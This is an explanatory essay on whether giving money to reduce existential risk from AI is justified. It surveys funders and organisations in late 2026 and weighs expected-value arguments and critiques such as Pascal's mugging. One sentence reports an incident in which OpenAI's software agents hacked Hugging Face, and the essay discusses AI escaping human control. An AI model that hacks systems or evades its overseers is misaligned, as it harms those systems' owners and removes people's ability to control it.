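# Giving money to reduce existential risk from AI: whether it is justified, and how to judge the organisations that ask for it

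## What donors are asked to pay for

AI safety organisations are usually nonprofits, and their stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do research or test AI models, while others write policy papers, lobby, campaign or train newcomers to the field. They argue to donors that future AI might kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans, and that money spent now makes this less likely. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

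Donors meet milder and stronger versions of the claim. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety groups, that "The world is not ready for transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned that same month from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that people inside Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Anthropic itself has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit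 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

### A chain of claims

Taken apart, the request contains five claims:

1. Someone will build AI far more capable than today's, soon enough that preparing now makes sense.
2. Such AI may escape human control, and extinction or permanent disempowerment could follow.
3. Work done beforehand can lower the chance of that.
4. The organisation asking for money can do such work.
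5. It needs the money, so that a donation leads to work that would otherwise not happen.

A donor who rejects any one of these claims can decline to give, even if they accept the others. Someone who shares Huang's view will probably reject the claim about loss of control. A donor can also fear advanced AI and still think that nobody knows enough about future systems to prepare for them, in which case early work is mostly wasted. Another might accept every argument about AI but doubt a particular team's ability. And a donor can accept all the other claims but deny that money is needed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the cause, told its readers in September 2026 that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered".

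The doubts also compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a donor can find each claim likely but still doubt that they are all true. This calculation is simplified, because how far the work lowers the risk and how good the organisation is at it are matters of degree. Giving could still be justified at 33%, or at a much lower figure, because the size of what is at stake also matters.

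People usually weigh the two together by calculating expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. For example, a traveller buys a $400 plane ticket, and the airline offers to make it refundable for $30. If she has a 10% chance of cancelling, the refund option is worth $40 to her on average (0.10 × $400), so she should buy it. At a 5% chance it is worth $20, so she should decline. Even at a 10% chance, she will most likely take the flight and get nothing for her $30, but that doesn't make buying the option a mistake.

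Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described the organisation's early interest in AI in similar terms. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it began to look at the subject about ten years ago, when this seemed odd to most people, because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The inputs are harder to estimate for AI, however. The traveller knows the price of her ticket and has some idea how often she cancels trips, but a donor to AI safety has no comparable record for the probability of catastrophe, and still less for how much a gift would change it.

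### Why counting results does not carry over

Charity evaluators do their best work when a charity does the same thing many times and someone can measure the results. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. The foundation's page *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) lists running totals of $1.14 billion raised, 473.7 million nets funded and 852.7 million people protected, or about $2.41 raised per net. The totals alone would prove little, but researchers can estimate roughly what it costs to save a life by comparing malaria in places that received nets with malaria in places that did not. If surveys show that one kind of net wears out early, the charity can buy another kind next time.

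Donors can't judge work on extinction risk by a series of past outcomes, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to evaluate the work. If it hasn't happened by 2060, donors still won't know whether the work helped or the danger was never real, because they can't observe what would have happened without the charities.

An AI safety organisation can count its papers, tests, trainees and meetings with officials, but these all come before any reduction in risk. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new groups in the field, reports 30 organisations and companies launched, 200 career transitions supported and $500 million in later funding raised, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders kept by an online grant platform. These figures measure activity. To conclude that the activity lowers risk, a donor has to believe the organisation's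 theory of change, which is its account of how the work should lead to the goal. A training programme could double its intake every year and achieve nothing, or do harm, if its graduates went on to speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Professional funders have the same problem and rely on judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the older funders in the field, asks a panel of recommenders to enter numbers for each applicant. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes these numbers as estimates of marginal utility, meaning how much good a further dollar would do there. The estimates are informed opinions, and no later measurement will show which recommender was right about the risk of extinction.

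### The organisations

Technical research receives some of the largest grants. For example, Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood is a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which means methods for preventing harm from an AI system even if that system is working against its overseers. Its staff helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers.

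Donors are also asked to fund model testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. It announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models.

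Policy research produces analysis that officials and legislators can use. The Institute for Law & AI does legal research, and its EU team receives money from the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools gifts from more than a dozen donors. Lobbying groups press for particular rules. Public First Action, a bipartisan American group, has received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026. When Anthropic announced a contribution, the policies it listed included export controls on AI chips and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

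PauseAI is a movement that tries to persuade the public that governments should halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Astral Codex Ten recommends it but warns that its global and American branches "recently split acrimoniously", so a donor has to find out which branch is asking for money. Training organisations bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, has raised $71 million and grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months, according to its chief executive. It now also makes grants. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had counted 1,276 grants from BlueDot worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them made that year. A donor who likes BlueDot's courses may therefore end up paying for its grants.

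In the United States, donors to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit can claim a tax deduction, but the law limits the nonprofit's lobbying and forbids it to support candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction.

The division affects who can fund what. Astral Codex Ten points out that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and so depend on small donors.

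### Who pays in late 2026

Most of the money comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. By its own figures, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

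AI safety has also grown as a share of Coefficient's giving, from roughly a third in 2025 to about half in 2026, judging by the totals reported for those years. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Smith puts the total for 2026 at about $2 billion.

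SFF began in 2019 as a vehicle for the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In 2025 it expected to distribute $34.92 million in its main round. For 2026 its recommenders proposed $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than double the upper end of the fund's forecast. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this. The other $29.03 million comes from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, so the two best-known sources of AI safety grants now both distribute his money.

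Manifund's directory gives a rough picture of the wider field. Its figures mix published totals with targets and guesses, and the directory warns that some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Who can give through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Donors of more than $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No route for outside donors |
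| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Private funds, for gifts over $100,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | No stated policy |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Anyone |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Anyone |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because it combines two public lists of grants that cover somewhat more. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants.

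A person with a few hundred dollars will probably use one of the options in the last two rows, unless they give directly to an organisation. Manifund lets donors choose among public proposals. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and makes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024. The options in this table that are open to the general public total about $12 million for 2026, a little over 1% of Coefficient's expected total.

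AI companies have so far paid for little of this research through common funds. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a pooled AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund held just over $10 million, and Manifund reports that it now seems to be winding down. Larger sums may come from the companies' owners.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traces three streams of possible giving from the flotation:

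- The company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic has given no timetable for distributing it and says that it will not use the shares for lobbying.
- About half the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share pledged. One estimate puts the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027.
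- The seven co-founders say that they will give away 80% of their own holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They do not bind anyone in law, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

No one knows how much of this will reach AI safety. The uses Anthropic has mentioned for its fund include gifts to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Its separate commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. The Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

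The best-known figure for the whole funding wave comes from Berger, who told Smith in an interview published in September that AI wealth might add "$40-ish billion" a year to philanthropy. This projection covers all causes, from malaria to farm animals. It is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger's figure assumes that both IPOs happen and that the new donors spend 10% of those assets every year. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that nobody has committed the money.

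The amount given each year depends heavily on the spending rate. At 5%, roughly the minimum that US law sets for private foundations, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion a year, and many employees will use donor-advised funds, which have no minimum. Even the full $40 billion would be about 6.5% of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, a total that Fortune (2026) takes from the Giving USA Foundation. But one-fortieth of Berger's figure would match everything that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Funding on that scale bears on whether a small gift still adds anything and how freely recipients can criticise the companies whose shares fund them.

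## The case for giving: large stakes and affordable reductions in risk

People who favour giving to AI safety argue that extinction would be so bad that even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal of money. Some count everyone who would never be born as part of the loss, while others count only the people who would be killed. A donor has to choose between these views, because the choice can change the estimated value of a gift by many orders of magnitude.

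### Counting future generations

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives an early form of the argument from future generations. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars, and that about ten billion biological humans could live around each of them. On these figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

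Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should care much more about reducing existential risk than about speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or delay settlement by decades at most. If the future could last a billion years, raising the probability that it happens at all by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. This argument depends on two moral assumptions that many people reject: that it is a loss if a happy person never comes to exist, and that wellbeing in the distant future matters about as much as wellbeing now.

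Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main moral consideration in choices made today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger claim about the most important decisions people face, including how to spend money. They argue that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything more than about a hundred years from now.

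To support this, they look for a way to spend money that would do many times more expected good after that date than the best anyone can achieve before it. Their near-term benchmark is bed nets, which they assume save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of today's actions often fade too much to do much for people living thousands of years from now, but they point out that some conditions last a very long time once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Permanent rule by an AI system, or by a dictator who used one to keep power, might be another. If someone can change the chance that the world ends up in such a condition, the effects will last as long as the condition does.

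How much is at stake then depends on how many people the future would otherwise contain. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number:

- 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion people living in each century.
- 10¹⁸ lives, a low estimate that gives a minute probability to humans settling the solar system.
- 10²⁴ lives, their main estimate, which they consider the lowest reasonable figure.

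The main estimate is so high because very large futures dominate the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² expected lives. The largest figures therefore depend on small probabilities of enormous futures, and some philosophers think such probabilities should carry much less weight.

### A published estimate for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill also give a cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety work. It is simple enough to check by hand, because it multiplies three numbers:

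1. The chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They use 0.1% and call this highly conservative, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5%.
2. The share of those catastrophes that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent. They use 1%.
3. The expected number of future lives.

Multiplying the first two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for $1 billion. Each $100 therefore lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. On the low estimate this rises to a million lives, and on the main estimate to a trillion. Even the smallest of these figures is 4,000 times the number of lives that $100 would save if spent on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill think that the same reasoning applies to individual donors much as it does to a whole society.

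The result depends most on the number of future lives, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of that number vary by a factor of ten billion. But a donor has most reason to doubt the assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, because no experiment or track record supports it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

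That figure is also out of date in one respect, because when Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Coefficient Giving was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk, under 3% of what it expects to commit in 2026. They say their argument depends crucially on the problem being neglected, and they aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent a large share of its income on such work. The world spends nowhere near that much, but the next $1 billion probably buys less safety than the first would have.

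There is a mathematical reason to expect this, besides funders' tendency to pick the best projects first. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley illustrate it with an invented example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if another measure has already halved the other chance.

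### Counting only people alive now

Many donors do not accept that failing to create future people is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom writes that if only existing people count, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut perhaps 40 years from the life of each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. He puts this in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should treat extinction as one very important problem among several, although Bostrom adds that the stakes rise again if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space.

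In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that concern for living people is enough to justify governments spending far more on prevention than they do now. They also see a political problem with the longtermist argument. If losing future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on their citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and few voters would accept that.

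They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which US agencies already apply to things like road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. A package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
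3. Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that. Across 330 million Americans, this comes to 181,500 expected lives saved.
4. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on saving a life is $7 million. At that price, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

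The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs, and think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that reduction, together with the department's central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

A donor should expect to save lives for less money than a government would accept. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of five billion deaths saves five million expected lives around the world, at a cost of $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that will pay $7 million to save one of its citizens, but poor value for a donor, who could save a life for a few thousand dollars through the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Even with the more optimistic cut of 0.5 points, saving a life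 would cost $16,000.

AI safety spending could still be much more cost-effective than the package as a whole. Most of the $400 billion is for pandemic defences, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If that $10 billion lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points, it would save lives for $5,000 each.

Donors might also achieve more per dollar by trying to influence government spending. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people willing to make sacrifices for others should press for these policies, because politicians have little reason to adopt them without pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $40 million of advocacy makes the whole package 1% more likely to pass. That would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $800 of donors' money per life, although taxpayers would still have to pay for the package itself.

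### The break-even point

Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the spending saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 spends 40 times as much per life.

Since the 0.1 points is invented, it is more useful to work out the smallest reduction in risk that would do as much good as giving to the other charity. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to that charity would save 200,000 people, or 0.0025% of 8 billion. To match it, $1 billion spent on AI safety must lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.0025 percentage points. A $1,000 gift is a millionth of that sum, so it must lower the risk by at least 2.5 in 100 billion.

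The $5,000 is close to current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes and estimates their average cost per life saved on grants made from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Cut in extinction risk that a $1,000 gift must achieve to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 3.6 in 100 billion |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 3.1 in 100 billion |
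| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 | 2.8 in 100 billion |
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 2.3 in 100 billion |

These averages describe past grants, and the next gift may do less. GiveWell (2021) expects its programmes to become less cost-effective over time, because it fills the best funding gaps first. This would slightly lower the reduction in risk that a gift to AI safety must achieve to match them. Counting years of life instead of lives raises it. Malaria kills mostly young children, so if a saved child lives for another 60 years, while the average person would lose Bostrom's 40 years to extinction, the required reduction in risk is 50% larger.

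Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk of extinction, so any figure for it is a judgement.

Shulman and Thornley are open about how they reached their estimate. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds, all consistent with what people knew in 2025, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the claim precise and easy to disagree with, but it gives a sceptic no new evidence.

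Greaves and MacAskill's inputs show how much depends on it. If their catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, a 0.001% reduction for $1 billion saves 80,000 present lives, at $12,500 each. This is two and a half times too expensive to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000. They meant their inputs as lower bounds, however, and less cautious ones give very different answers:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Cost per present life if $1bn prevents 1% of cases | If it prevents 0.1% | If it prevents 0.01% |
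|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |

A donor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should prefer AI safety to bed nets if spending $1 billion on it eliminates 0.1% of that risk, but should prefer bed nets if it eliminates only 0.01%. I know of no measurement that could distinguish between these two effects.

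The table also overstates the benefit of giving if the danger is far off. Greaves and MacAskill's probabilities cover a century, and many of today's adults will die of other causes before it ends. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore use the chance of catastrophe within the next few decades. A catastrophe in which AI took power but left people alive would also need separate treatment.

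### Why high risk may shrink the stakes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that high risk can make it less valuable to make the world safer, because it also means that humanity probably has a short future to lose.

He starts with a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity enjoys the value of a century only if it survives that century. The chance of surviving *i* centuries in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is the sum of *v*(1 − *r*)ⁱ over all centuries to come, which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

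At a risk of 20% per century, which is close to some well-known estimates, the expected future is worth only four centuries. The last column of the table gives the value of removing 0.1 percentage points of risk in the present century alone:

| Constant risk per century | Expected value of the future | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 0.005 centuries |
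| 10% | 9 centuries | 0.01 centuries |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 1 century |

The same cut is worth 200 times more in the safest of these worlds than in the most dangerous. Because removing 0.1 points may be easier when there is more risk to remove, Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by a given fraction, and finds that the starting level then makes no difference. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk is never worth more than one century.

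This makes a large difference to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. If the risk stays at 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, surviving the present one is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, rather than 10¹⁴. Their $100 would then do as much good as saving 0.05 lives, down from 100, which is only twice their figure for bed nets. A donor who believes in a 20% risk would probably put AI's share of it well above 0.1%, which would raise the result again, but it would remain far below the trillion lives of the main estimate.

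Thorstad also allows for future centuries being better or more populous than this one. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 50 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.2%, but only half of one if it is 20%, because at the higher risk humanity is unlikely to last long enough for growth to add much.

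In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines particular estimates and finds two kinds of risk confused in some of them. Period risk is the chance of extinction in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of extinction at some point over many periods, which is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ for *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each. Modest period risks quickly produce a high cumulative risk. At 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 2 in 10 billion chance of lasting a hundred.

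Thorstad's main example comes from Bostrom, who supposed in 2013 that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct if the cut is in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be below about 2 in a million in each of ten million centuries, which is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than a 20% risk. A donation today might lower the risk this century, but it is hard to see how it could keep the risk that low for the rest of the billion years.

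Even if a charity eliminates one danger, the others remain. Thorstad shows how much this matters by adjusting an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from disease by 1%. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money lowers the danger only in the present century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

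### The longtermist answer

Longtermists can answer that the risk will not stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in unusual danger now because its technology has outrun its ability to manage it. On this view, the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives and learns to control that technology.

Thorstad's own formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. The expected value of the future is then about 6,400 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 80 centuries in the first case and a twentieth of a century in the second.

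For this to work, the risk has to fall very far. If it drops only to 1% per century, the same cut is worth about 0.8 centuries. It also has to fall soon, since at 20% per century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. And the risk from every source has to fall, including from technologies nobody has invented yet. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Longtermists who accept it have to believe both that the present danger is very high and that humanity could soon become almost perfectly safe.

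But they need not be confident that it is true. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall in the way just described, and otherwise it stays at 20%, then cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.85 centuries. That is 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay replying to him, restates his point using a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. But 0.0045% of a billion years is still 45,000 years. I think this reply shows that the future could still matter a great deal. The most extravagant totals still depend on small probabilities.

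The argument from present people largely avoids Thorstad's objections because it does not count the far future. Even if humanity were certain to die out in 2200, preventing extinction in 2035 would save eight billion lives. Other dangers reduce the benefit slightly, since someone saved from an AI catastrophe might later die in a nuclear war. But if the total risk is 20% per century, the chance of another such catastrophe in the following 40 years is only about 9%. Thorstad says that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, even if its value isn't astronomical.

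However, a donor who ignores the far future has much less room for error about what the money achieves. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and the alternative to AI safety is a charity that saves a life for $5,000. A donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives should still prefer AI safety if $1 billion reduces the risk by only 1/250,000 as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume. A donor who counts only people alive today should choose the other charity if $1 billion reduces the risk by less than 1/20 as much as they assume.

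## The case against betting on tiny chances

If every possible future person counts, a donor can doubt almost every number in the case for AI safety and still prefer it to bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate could be 40 trillion times too high before bed nets did as much good. Longtermists may find this reassuring, but critics think it shows that something is wrong with the argument, because a conclusion that holds despite an error that large hardly depends on evidence.

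### Pascal's mugging

The problem with betting on tiny chances is usually introduced through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion layers. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

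Yudkowsky, a co-founder of one of the first AI safety organisations, asked how an ideal reasoner should respond. One well-known method, Solomonoff induction, makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat is only a little less probable than a threat against a handful of people, while it would have incomparably more victims. Anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of victims has to pay. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

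*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for repayment the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises 2,000 times what is in the wallet, but Pascal refuses because a thief is much less likely to have 20,000 livres than 100. Next, the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver any reward he promises, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so when the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, an expected return of 100 days, Pascal hands it over.

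Pascal may have been wrong to accept the same probability for promises of every size. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promise grew. Much of the argument about charities is over how quickly the probability should fall as the promised benefit grows.

Some fundraising appeals look like the mugger's offer. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that he had often met people who thought charities working against extinction must be the best to support. They thought saving humanity was worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" was enough. In 2012 he described a similar defence of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is now called MIRI. Its supporters told him it was a good investment even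 if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, because its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success was enough. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging.

Both arguments rely on a payoff big enough to make up for whatever probability the listener will admit to. The argument for donating therefore supports every organisation with the same goal equally, however badly run, and can't help a donor choose between them. It also makes investigation pointless, since finding that a project is a thousand times less likely to succeed than its staff believe would not change the decision.

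Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) adds that anyone can invent more high-stakes stories. For example, a dictator named Carol might one day torture every living being for a very long time, and a donation today might bring her to power. Most people would give this a probability far below 1%, because nobody has offered any evidence for it. Thorstad thinks that longtermists should likewise need evidence to give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1%.

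The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, answered that this kind of scenario is far less credible than the hope that the present danger will pass. He also said that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that anyone who found 1% too high was free to dispute it. That seems right, but in saying so he concedes that the probability needs its own argument. Repeating the move also shrinks the overall probability quickly. If five independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 1 in 10 billion.

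### Adjusting for unreliable estimates

Karnofsky explains the problem with an example about restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second, because three perfect scores could easily be luck. He thinks donors should treat estimates of a charity's effectiveness the same way. They should start with a prior, which is what they would expect of a charity before seeing the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

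GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Suppose that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The prior has mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *x* with an error of standard deviation *e*. The donor's best guess is then:

(*μ*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Doubling the error in an estimate therefore cuts its weight to a quarter.

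Suppose a donor's prior for the good a charity does per dollar has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, in some unit. If someone estimates that a charity achieves 10, with an error of 1, the prior and the estimate have equal weight, so the best guess is halfway between them, at 5.5. If a second charity has an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, that estimate has only a millionth of the prior's weight, so the best guess is (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. The second charity's estimate is 100 times as large, but the best guess for it is barely above average and well below the best guess for the first.

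The mugger fares worse in Karnofsky's example, which uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and supposes that a claim of size *X* also has an error of size *X*. The adjusted estimate is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Above 1, promising more makes the offer less attractive. A donor who instead allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as the promise grows. Even this large a discount gives no protection, because it is the same for every claim.

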